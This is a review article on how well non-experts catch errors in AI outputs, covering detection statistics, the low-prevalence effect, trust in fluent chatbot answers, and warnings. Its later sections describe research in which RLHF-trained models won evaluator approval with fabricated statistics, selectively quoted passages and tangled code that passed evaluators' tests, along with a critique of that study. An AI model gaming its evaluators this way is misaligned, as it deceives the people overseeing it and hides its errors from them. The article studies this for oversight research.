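# How reliably non-experts detect errors and harmful outputs from AI systems

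## Who counts as a non-expert, and how error detection is measured

AI systems produce answers, programs and advice faster than specialists can check them, so non-experts do much of the checking. A non-expert is someone without training in the subject of the output under review, however much schooling they have had in other subjects. A surgeon reading a contract drafted by a chatbot, for example, is a non-expert.

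Non-experts judge AI outputs in several settings, and a mistake has different consequences in each. In everyday use, the reader is often the only check. Someone who asks about a drug interaction or a visa deadline may act on a wrong reply without checking it closely, and be harmed as a result. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI tools, checked more or less closely depending on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some deliberately left low-priority work unchecked. An experiment that pays people to look for errors therefore measures what they can catch when they try, which is probably more than they catch in everyday use.

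Developers also pay people to score or compare a model's outputs, then train the model towards the outputs rated highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater's mistake does more damage than a user's because the training also affects answers that nobody rated. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of ratings, but systematic mistakes shared by many raters don't. If raters regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training pushes the model towards confident wrong answers. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of these systematic mistakes. It also cites judges who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run.

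In evaluation, researchers use human verdicts to decide which of two models is better or whether a model is fit for release, and wrong verdicts can lead them to rank the worse model higher. Red teaming means probing an AI system to find harmful or incorrect behaviour. Some red-teamers look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce content its safeguards should block. If a volunteer mistakes a dangerous reply for a harmless one, the flaw remains and the developer counts the attempt as a success for the safeguards.

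### The public, crowdworkers and professionals outside their field

Research on non-experts draws on three groups, and a result for one may not hold for the others. Members of the public use AI for their own purposes and have a stake in the answer. Crowdworkers sign up through an online platform that pays them per task or per session. They are practised at following instructions and often have a reason to work fast. Professionals working outside their field are used to scrutinising work but lack the relevant facts. A software engineer auditing an unfamiliar codebase is in a similar position, and AISI expects that people who audit the work of AI research agents often will be too.

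It can be hard to tell whether a study tested experts or non-experts, because self-reported expertise is weak evidence of actual expertise. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if the word "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English scored 68.5%, other crowdworkers scored 69.0%, and student annotators recruited locally by the researchers scored 80.8%. The paper's explanation is that the recruitment platform's category, expertise in "English language", did not convey that the researchers wanted people trained in linguistics.

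Published descriptions of annotators are often incomplete. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 human labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on natural language processing. The papers frequently stated the annotators' expertise but often left out their training, language proficiency, pay and how much they agreed with each other, especially when they were judging model output.

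### Provoking a failure, noticing it, judging how bad it is

Getting a model to fail takes persistence and ingenuity, or sometimes only luck. Noticing the failure takes knowledge or a way of checking, and judging its seriousness takes a sense of what would happen if somebody acted on it. People can be good at one of these and poor at the others. A teenager might get a chatbot to explain how to make a poison without knowing whether the explanation is correct. A toxicologist would know at once, but might never have got the model to write it. A nurse could spot that a dose is wrong without knowing whether the error would be trivial or lethal for that patient.

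Studies can unintentionally conflate provoking a failure with noticing it. When the person attacking a model also judges whether the attack worked, the count of successful attacks depends on both skills, so a low count could result from weakness at either.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a cue to the problem has to be available and the person has to notice it and interpret it correctly. A garbled sentence gives any reader a cue, but a fluent sentence with a false date gives none to a reader who doesn't already know the date, however carefully they read.

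### Catch rate, miss rate, false alarm rate and discrimination

The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful outputs that a judge flags. The miss rate is the share of those outputs that the judge accepts, so the two rates add up to one. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the judge wrongly flags. A single accuracy figure doesn't show any of these rates. For example, suppose three people each read the same 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong.

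| | Approves everything | Flags freely | Flags sparingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught, out of 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Sound outputs flagged, out of 90 | 0 | 18 | 5 |
| Accuracy over all 100 | 90% | 78% | 88% |
| Share of flags that are right | no flags | 25% | 38% |

If 10 of 100 AI outputs are wrong, a reviewer who approves all of them is 90% accurate but catches no errors. A reviewer who flags freely, catching 60% of the errors but also flagging 20% of the correct outputs, makes 6 correct flags and 72 correct approvals, for 78% accuracy. Only a quarter of this reviewer's 24 flags are right. Because approving everything gives high accuracy when errors are rare, an accuracy figure means little unless the study also reports the share of outputs that were wrong.

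Is the free flagger better at telling right from wrong than the sparing one, or just quicker to complain? Discrimination is the ability to tell wrong outputs from sound ones, whatever the person's tendency to approve. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, measures it with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the free flagger, 60% becomes 0.25 and 20% becomes −0.84, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. For the sparing flagger, 30% becomes −0.52 and 5.6% becomes −1.59, which also gives about 1.1. A person who flagged outputs at random would score zero. The two flaggers therefore distinguish errors from correct outputs about equally well, but they differ in their decision threshold, or criterion, which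 is how much evidence they need before flagging an output. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with the time wasted rechecking a correct output.

### Why raters can agree 90% of the time and hardly agree at all

Many studies have no independent way of knowing which outputs were wrong, so they report how much several judges agreed. Raw agreement makes judges look better than they are, just as accuracy does for someone who approves everything. Two raters who each approve nearly all outputs will agree on most of them, even if they choose which ones to flag at random.

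Agreement statistics correct for this. The simplest is Cohen's kappa, for two raters. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce given how often each rater uses each verdict, and divides by the most that this difference could have been:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the invented figures below, two raters judge two batches of 100 outputs.

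| | Few flags | Many flags |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 89 | 45 |
| Only the first rater flags | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater flags | 5 | 5 |
| Both flag | 1 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 88.7% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.80 |

In the first batch, each of the two raters approves 94 outputs and flags 6. Together they flag 11 different outputs, but both flag only one of them, so they agree on 90% of the batch. Chance alone would produce 88.7% agreement (0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06), so almost none of their agreement can be attributed to skill.

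*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of this. Two veterinary specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged each dog fit or unfit for breeding. They agreed on 88% of the eyes, but kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the numbers so that both verdicts were about equally common, while keeping agreement at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77. A low kappa on rare failures therefore does not prove that the raters were careless, and kappas from studies with different shares of bad outputs are hard to compare.

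Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha can also handle missing ratings and graded scales. *Measuring agreement among several raters* reports that every kappa-type measure can give a low score even when raw agreement is high, so both have this problem. A high score also doesn't show that the raters are right, since people who share a misconception will agree about it.

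### Where reference answers come from

To score a judge, researchers need a reference answer, the verdict they treat as correct. They may be able to test a program by running it, and they use the answer key for an exam question. Sometimes they plant errors in sound text so that they know where the errors are, although planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make. Very often the reference is the verdict of other people, either specialists, who disagree among themselves, or a majority of annotators.

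Any of these can be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of very difficult academic questions. The official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible. Preference data also contain errors. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of the 8,552 test pairs in HH-RLHF, a public collection of paired chatbot replies in which people marked the one they preferred. An automatic method flagged 450 suspicious pairs, which AI models from three providers then reviewed. At least two of the three models confirmed an error in 118 pairs, but all three agreed on only 38, so the estimated number of errors depends on how many models must agree.

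Errors in benchmark labels persist because the labels rarely change after release. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) found that later benchmarks copied these labels, including the mistakes. It traced the mistakes to mechanical labelling rules, faults in the source data, and ambiguous questions with no single defensible answer.

Errors in the answer key lower the scores of people who judge correctly. Suppose the key for 100 outputs lists 10 as wrong but omits 5 others that are also wrong. A reader who correctly flags all 15 is scored as having raised 5 false alarms.

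### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when prevalence, the share of items that contain a target, is low. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* recounts older research on vigilance, which had already shown that people get worse at detecting infrequent signals the longer they keep watch. Those signals were brief, so a watcher could miss one by looking away. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* stresses that in visual search the picture stays in view until the person decides. This makes search the closer analogy to reading a chatbot's answer. People still miss more targets in visual search when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the first experiment on this, in which misses rose from 7%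 to 30% as prevalence fell from 50% to 1%.

Experts can also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 normal ones to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists. They spread these over nine months so that only about 1% of cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, but seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

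Rarity seems mainly to raise people's threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target (a standardised shift of 1.8) but had no reliable effect on how well they told targets from non-targets. In terms of the three readers above, people move from flagging freely to flagging sparingly. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true figure is probably lower. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation, attributing most misses to drifting attention.

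Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every item whether they had been right. Without feedback the effect shrinks, and in some sorting tasks it reverses, as people begin to count borderline cases once clear ones become scarce. Chatbot users seldom find out which answers were wrong, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them.

The low-prevalence effect is also hard to reduce. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review several failed remedies, including enforced delays and showing people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at. Planting extra known targets helped in their own experiments, but mostly for targets that resembled the planted ones. Adding more judges can make detection worse. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling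 Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed how students sorted images of blood cells, 10% of them cancerous. The students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and a majority vote of seven missed even more.

This matters for AI because models now make errors rarely enough to put their readers in a similar position. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated attempt and on close variants of the question, the same five averaged 85.8%. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these are not everyday error rates. Still, the top five's single-try error rate of 2%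 to 4% is close to the 2–5% prevalence used in most of the meta-analysis's experiments.

Those experiments used material such as letters and X-ray images, so applying the result to prose or code is an inference. AISI lists how auditors cope with nearly error-free work as a research question. Research on automation is consistent with the result, however. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected fewer of a system's failures when the system was more reliable. Part of the difficulty is that when errors are rare, most flags can be false alarms. If 30 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, the free flagger with a 60% catch rate still catches 18 of them but also raises 194 false alarms, so only about one flag in twelve is right.

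## Ordinary readers judging fluent factual answers

Rare errors are hard for anyone to catch, but readers without specialist knowledge also do poorly when errors are common. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Between a third and a half of the answers were wrong.

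The 301 participants in the two main experiments were native English speakers living in the United States, with a median age of 34. They earned about $12 an hour through the recruitment platform Prolific. Each participant read 40 answers. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that runs from high-school to professional level, with answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions with answers from a small version of GPT-4o. In the first experiment, every answer came with the model's ordinary explanation.

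All three models are now old, and the researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, which made errors more common. GPT-4o answered 85% of a large trivia sample correctly but only 63% of the questions in the experiment. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5 answered 55% correctly and PaLM 2 answered 50%.

### What the models knew and what readers could tell

Steyvers and colleagues compared human confidence with model confidence. Human confidence is the reader's estimate of the chance that an answer is right. Model confidence is calculated from the probabilities a language model gives to each possible next word, and the reader never sees it. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured how much probability the model put on its chosen letter compared with the other three. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true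 or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

Someone is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so 80% of the answers they are 80% sure about should be correct. To measure calibration error, the researchers grouped judgements into bands by confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were correct. If readers are 90% sure of ten answers and six are correct, that band is off by 30 percentage points. The researchers then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more judgements. The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' calibration error and the model's.

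Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. A reader who said "63%" to every trivia answer would be almost perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell correct answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The discrimination gap is the difference between the model's AUC and the readers'.

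| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error, readers | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| AUC, model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC, readers | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3 under the usual bell-curve assumptions. GPT-4o's own confidence achieved a d′ of about 1.1, the same level as both the free and sparing flaggers in the earlier example. So the models had information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations didn't convey it to readers.

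GPT-4o had a calibration gap of only 0.02, but its discrimination gap of 0.19 was the widest of the three. One reason the calibration gap was small is probably that GPT-4o was right more often, so high trust in it was closer to the truth. If so, readers who trust everything will become better calibrated as models improve, without getting any better at spotting the remaining errors. The gap is also small partly because the measure penalises underconfidence as well as overconfidence, and GPT-4o was somewhat underconfident. On a measure that counts only overconfidence, readers scored 0.08 and the model 0.01.

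People who felt knowledgeable about a topic weren't much better at judging answers on it either. Among people judging GPT-3.5's answers, those who expected to get more than half the questions on a topic right had an AUC of 0.60, against 0.58 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The multiple-choice groups also had to choose their own answers after reading the model's. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants would therefore have scored slightly higher by always copying the model.

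### Length and expressed uncertainty

In the second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers had the models write long and short explanations, plus a bare version that gave only the answer and a statement of certainty. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the bare versions had about nine. Each version began with some form of "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure".

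People believed longer explanations more, but length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare versions, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference. The hundred extra words of reasoning apparently gave readers without subject knowledge nothing they could use to check the answer. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations shallowly and took length as a sign of accuracy.

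They also suggest two reasons why explanations sound more confident than the model is, though they tested neither. One is that developers train models to give answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. The other is that once a model has produced an answer, it may generate whatever text best fits that answer, so the explanation sounds assertive even when the answer was close to a guess.

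Readers trusted an answer much less when it began with "I am not sure". But the researchers had spread the uncertainty phrases evenly over the questions, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right. To estimate the effect of honest hedging, they kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's confidence. In those ratings, the readers' AUC was 0.69 for GPT-3.5, 0.65 for PaLM 2 and 0.69 for GPT-4o. Calibration error fell to 0.15, 0.23 and 0.11, respectively.

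That result comes from a simulation. No one in the experiment used a chatbot whose hedges consistently matched its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results, which probably makes the figures look slightly better. For GPT-3.5, though, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was still 0.65, compared with 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

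More importantly, honest hedging would not make readers any better at finding errors themselves. They would be relying on the model's confidence estimates and could learn little beyond them. A wrong answer with a high confidence estimate would still reach them with "I am sure" attached. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions also did not improve in the simulation. People who rightly doubted the model's answer usually had no better answer to give.

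A 24-person study at Aalborg University in Denmark also found that confident wording raised trust. Participants rated confident answers as more credible and more often chose the chatbot as their main source of information. But some became suspicious when its answers sounded too confident, especially if it couldn't support them.

### Fluency and conversational style

Polished language can make up for false content in users' ratings. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarises an experiment in which users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt system that gave correct answers. If users had caught most of the errors, they would probably have rated the eloquent system much lower. But they rated whole systems rather than individual statements, so the result doesn't show what share of errors they caught.

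To test the effect of conversational style, Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 participants that they were helping to try out a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list, received an incorrect reply in a more or less conversational style, and rated the reply's credibility. Some of the falsehoods were extreme, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

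People trusted the conversational version more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to what they call the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and don't detect emotions. People applied this rule less when the assistant talked more like a person. Sundar adds that a conversational reply seems tailored to the user's question.

In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin had people take a difficult quiz with a chatbot's help. Those with a polite chatbot were less susceptible to its hallucinations (statements the model had made up). This doesn't strictly conflict with the finding on conversational style, since politeness is a different trait and the tasks differed. But the two findings make it unsafe to assume that a friendlier chatbot always makes errors harder to notice.

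### Wrong advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Participants in most of these studies had to rate every answer. In everyday life, people can also decline to form an opinion when they aren't sure, which is often sensible. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when AI advice is available.

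In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could write "I don't know" or leave a question blank. Some had access to advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the others had no AI.

The researchers chose questions about details that online text seldom mentions, so that the AI would be wrong. A model that has learned mostly from text tends to invent such details. Stronger models did better. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives, but were often right on the others. From the second experiment onwards, participants saw recorded answers from Step 3.5 Flash instead of live ones. The experiments therefore show how people respond when AI misleads them, but can't show how often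 this happens.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the next three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. These sums were small, but six correct answers would have added 60 cents to a fee of £0.30.

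| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When no payment was offered, people with AI answered correctly about a third as often as people without it. They were also far more confident. In the third experiment, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 76 with AI and 30 without. The results were much the same in the fifth experiment, where the advice appeared automatically beside each question instead of only on request, as in the other experiments.

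People who had the AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so it must have replaced some answers they would have got right by themselves. In the fourth experiment, without payment, 87% of answers were wrong with AI and 40% without it, calculated by subtracting the declined and correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on advice, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, even when they would have done better to move further.

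Paying people for accuracy helped somewhat. When paid, participants with AI gave more correct answers in all three experiments and, where they could choose whether to get advice, asked for it on fewer questions (4.5 of the six instead of 5.3 in the fourth experiment). The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken any effect of payment on how often people declined to answer, but found no sign of this. They conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement but not their ability to do so.

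The researchers didn't record whether anyone consulted other sources, so paid participants may simply have looked the answers up. But people without AI had the same reason to do so, and payment did not make them more accurate in the last two experiments, which favours the researchers' explanation, at least in part.

A larger limitation of the design is that the AI was almost always wrong, so anyone who ignored it did well, whereas ignoring a mostly reliable assistant would usually reduce accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that people might say "I don't know" at a different rate if the advice were usually correct. They also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave, who secretly varied whether the AI was right. In those experiments too, people who consulted an AI that was making mistakes became less accurate and more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure removed the pattern.

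### Do warnings and verification buttons help?

A warning that AI makes mistakes could lead people to read more carefully, so that they catch more errors and still accept sound answers. It could also just make them trust every answer less. They would then move from flagging sparingly to flagging freely, as in the earlier example, and catch more errors only by raising more false alarms. An experiment needs both true and false answers to distinguish these effects. Liao and Sundar used only false ones, and nearly all the advice in the film experiments was wrong.

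In a 2024 experiment, 419 people rated the accuracy of genuine text, text with minor hallucinations and text with major ones. Some of them received a warning about hallucinations, which lowered ratings of both kinds of hallucination without significantly changing ratings of genuine text. This is the most encouraging result for warnings because it suggests they can help readers distinguish accurate text from hallucinations. But a slightly lower rating doesn't mean that the reader would have rejected the statement, and a single experiment of this kind can't show whether a warning still works once people have seen it hundreds of times.

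Other studies found weaker effects from warnings. When 508 people read a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, a disclaimer about its uncertain training data had no significant effect on how credible they found the information or how trustworthy they found the source. Their existing attitudes mattered more. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* describes a research review that found weak and mixed effects from warnings in AI advisers that organisations provide to customers, patients, students and others. The review distinguishes doubting an answer from checking it, checking it successfully and acting differently as a result. Most of the studies it covered measured how much people relied on the AI, so they don't show whether a warned user would find the error.

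Liao and Sundar also tested ways of getting people to check. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button that showed whether evidence supported the reply. Some of them had to click it to continue, while for the rest it was optional. A control group had neither the icon nor the button. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and, according to McVerry, nearly half of those for whom it was optional clicked it.

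People who choose to check may be more suspicious to begin with, so their lower trust may not be entirely due to the tool. Every reply was false, so the experiment couldn't show whether people who checked a true reply would have trusted it more, as they should. An optional button also doesn't help people who never use it. In a separate experiment on searching with a chatbot, some participants checked every answer and others checked none, depending mainly on the characteristics of the user.

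## Paid checkers of long texts, programs and data analyses

Paid checkers have more reason to look closely than most of the readers described so far, who gained little by catching an error. They often have the source text or can run the program they are judging, but they still miss many errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid evaluators twice as much for a correct verdict on a reading question as for a wrong one. The evaluators accepted 41% of a small model's wrong answers. After the researchers trained the model to win approval, evaluators accepted 65% of its wrong answers.

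### How training for approval can hide errors

Wen and colleagues distinguish three scores, or rewards, that the output of a model trained with RLHF can receive. The true reward reflects what the developer wants, such as a program that works, but determining it usually takes experts with no time limit. The human reward is an individual evaluator's judgment, typically made in a hurry. Collecting even these judgments is too slow for training, so developers usually build a second AI model, called a reward model, to predict them. Its prediction is the proxy reward, the only one of the three that training directly increases.

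Training reinforces whatever raises the reward model's score, so it can favour persuasion over accuracy. Suppose, as an invented example, that evaluators approve 90% of correct answers, 30% of wrong answers with a weak argument and 70% of wrong answers with a convincing one, and that the reward model has learned to do the same. A model that answers half its questions correctly and argues its wrong answers weakly gets 60% of its answers approved. If it learns enough to answer 70% correctly, approval rises to 72%. If it instead learns only to argue its wrong answers convincingly, approval rises to 80%.

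Evaluators give outputs low scores when they notice errors, so training makes those errors rarer. Outputs with errors that evaluators overlook still get high scores. The errors that remain after training may therefore be harder to spot than the earlier ones, even if nobody intended this and there are just as many errors as before.

Still, a trick that raises the proxy reward may not fool people. In earlier research, a model trained to score well on an automatic measure of summary quality wrote barely readable summaries, a flaw that any human checker would have noticed. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could learn tricks from the proxy that also fooled human evaluators.

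### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a collection of passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chose between two answers to a question and wrote an argument for its choice. Groups of three to five readers with no time limit had determined the correct answers. The programming problems came from APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic puzzles with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its puzzle.

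Both models were small 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, Meta's Llama 2 and Deepseek-Coder. The researchers first trained them to imitate good answers and then trained them on a proxy reward. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar passages. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies.

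The researchers had too little human data to build a reward model for programs, so they watched how evaluators checked code in a pilot study. The evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. Passing these tests correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Actual correctness correlated less with human verdicts (0.49), so the verdicts depended more on whether a program handled easy cases than on whether it worked.

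For the main experiment, 35 freelancers judged the reading answers. They were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and they had three minutes per question with the passage on screen. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Because these students knew how to program, their results don't show what someone who can't read code would miss.

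The researchers also screened both groups in a practice round. They started with 45 freelancers and 20 students, and dropped those who blindly agreed with the model, checked carelessly or submitted verdicts that looked like ChatGPT's. The remaining evaluators were probably more careful than the average paid rater.

Checkers earned $3 for each correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for each wrong one. For programs, students earned $9 for a correct verdict if they claimed full confidence and $4 if they claimed 75%, while a wrong verdict earned $1 or $2. Students could therefore maximize their expected pay by always claiming full confidence in the verdict that seemed more likely, so Wen and colleagues warn against reading the stated confidence as a true probability.

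| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts, before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts, after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Miss rate, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Miss rate, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

The paper calls the miss rate a "false positive rate" because it treats approval as the positive verdict. To make the rates before and after training comparable, the researchers calculated them only on questions that the model got wrong both times. They also counted "unsure" as a rejection, so an evaluator who couldn't decide about a wrong answer counted as having caught it. The true miss rates are higher if undecided evaluators would in practice have approved some of those answers.

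Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. With the task-specific reward, evaluators' verdicts on reading questions were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Error rates rose for most evaluators: 71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% of those judging programs.

Evaluators didn't put less effort into checking the trained model's work either, at least for the programs. The students spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The freelancers used the full three minutes for both versions, so their times can't show whether they tried equally hard.

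### What made the wrong outputs convincing

Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. It might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, or invent evidence unrelated to its choice. After training, its arguments defended one answer throughout, and the invented evidence supported that answer. On a question about how redirecting funds to open-access journals would affect publishing, the untrained model defended the wrong answer with vague generalities, while the trained model defended it with what looked like quotations from economic studies, including figures in billions of dollars. An evaluator accepted the trained model's answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

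The trained model also picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Real quotations are harder to deal with than fabricated ones, because an evaluator who looks them up will find them.

The initial model's wrong programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests, although the model had never trained on those tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the initial model's passed 58% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed only 27%. But the initial model's program had a clear structure, so it was easy to see which part was wrong, while the trained model's had tangled nested loops and conditions and passed every test the evaluator tried.

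The trained model's programs were generally less readable, with fewer helper functions and more branching. Training had also reduced the number of mistakes that the student evaluators looked for first and were good at finding, such as code that would crash on an unusual input.

Wen and colleagues then trained models on true correctness instead of the proxy and had people judge their outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. These models did become more accurate, and the miss rate rose much less. The reading model's arguments remained unconvincing because it had not been rewarded for arguing well, and evaluators often marked them "unsure". This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made errors harder to catch.

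### Was the training realistic?

The paper describes its training as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They set out to build on the experiment, examined its code and found that the reward models for the reading task received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

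The model in training also received little of the story, because the code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it classified 86–88% of the cut ones as lacking enough information to settle the question. A model without that information can do little except guess and argue. In their reruns of the original training, the model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

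They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and required the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing text entirely explains that pattern. The newer model or the new prompts must have contributed, and the researchers did not test which.

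*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an earlier version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that they withheld the story on purpose, since real evaluators with limited time can't check a long article either, and that widely used training software also cuts long texts. The first point has some force, because people do rate answers whose sources they haven't read, and a reward model trained on their ratings will have the same weakness. But the original paper didn't mention the missing text, and a developer who noticed it would normally fix it.

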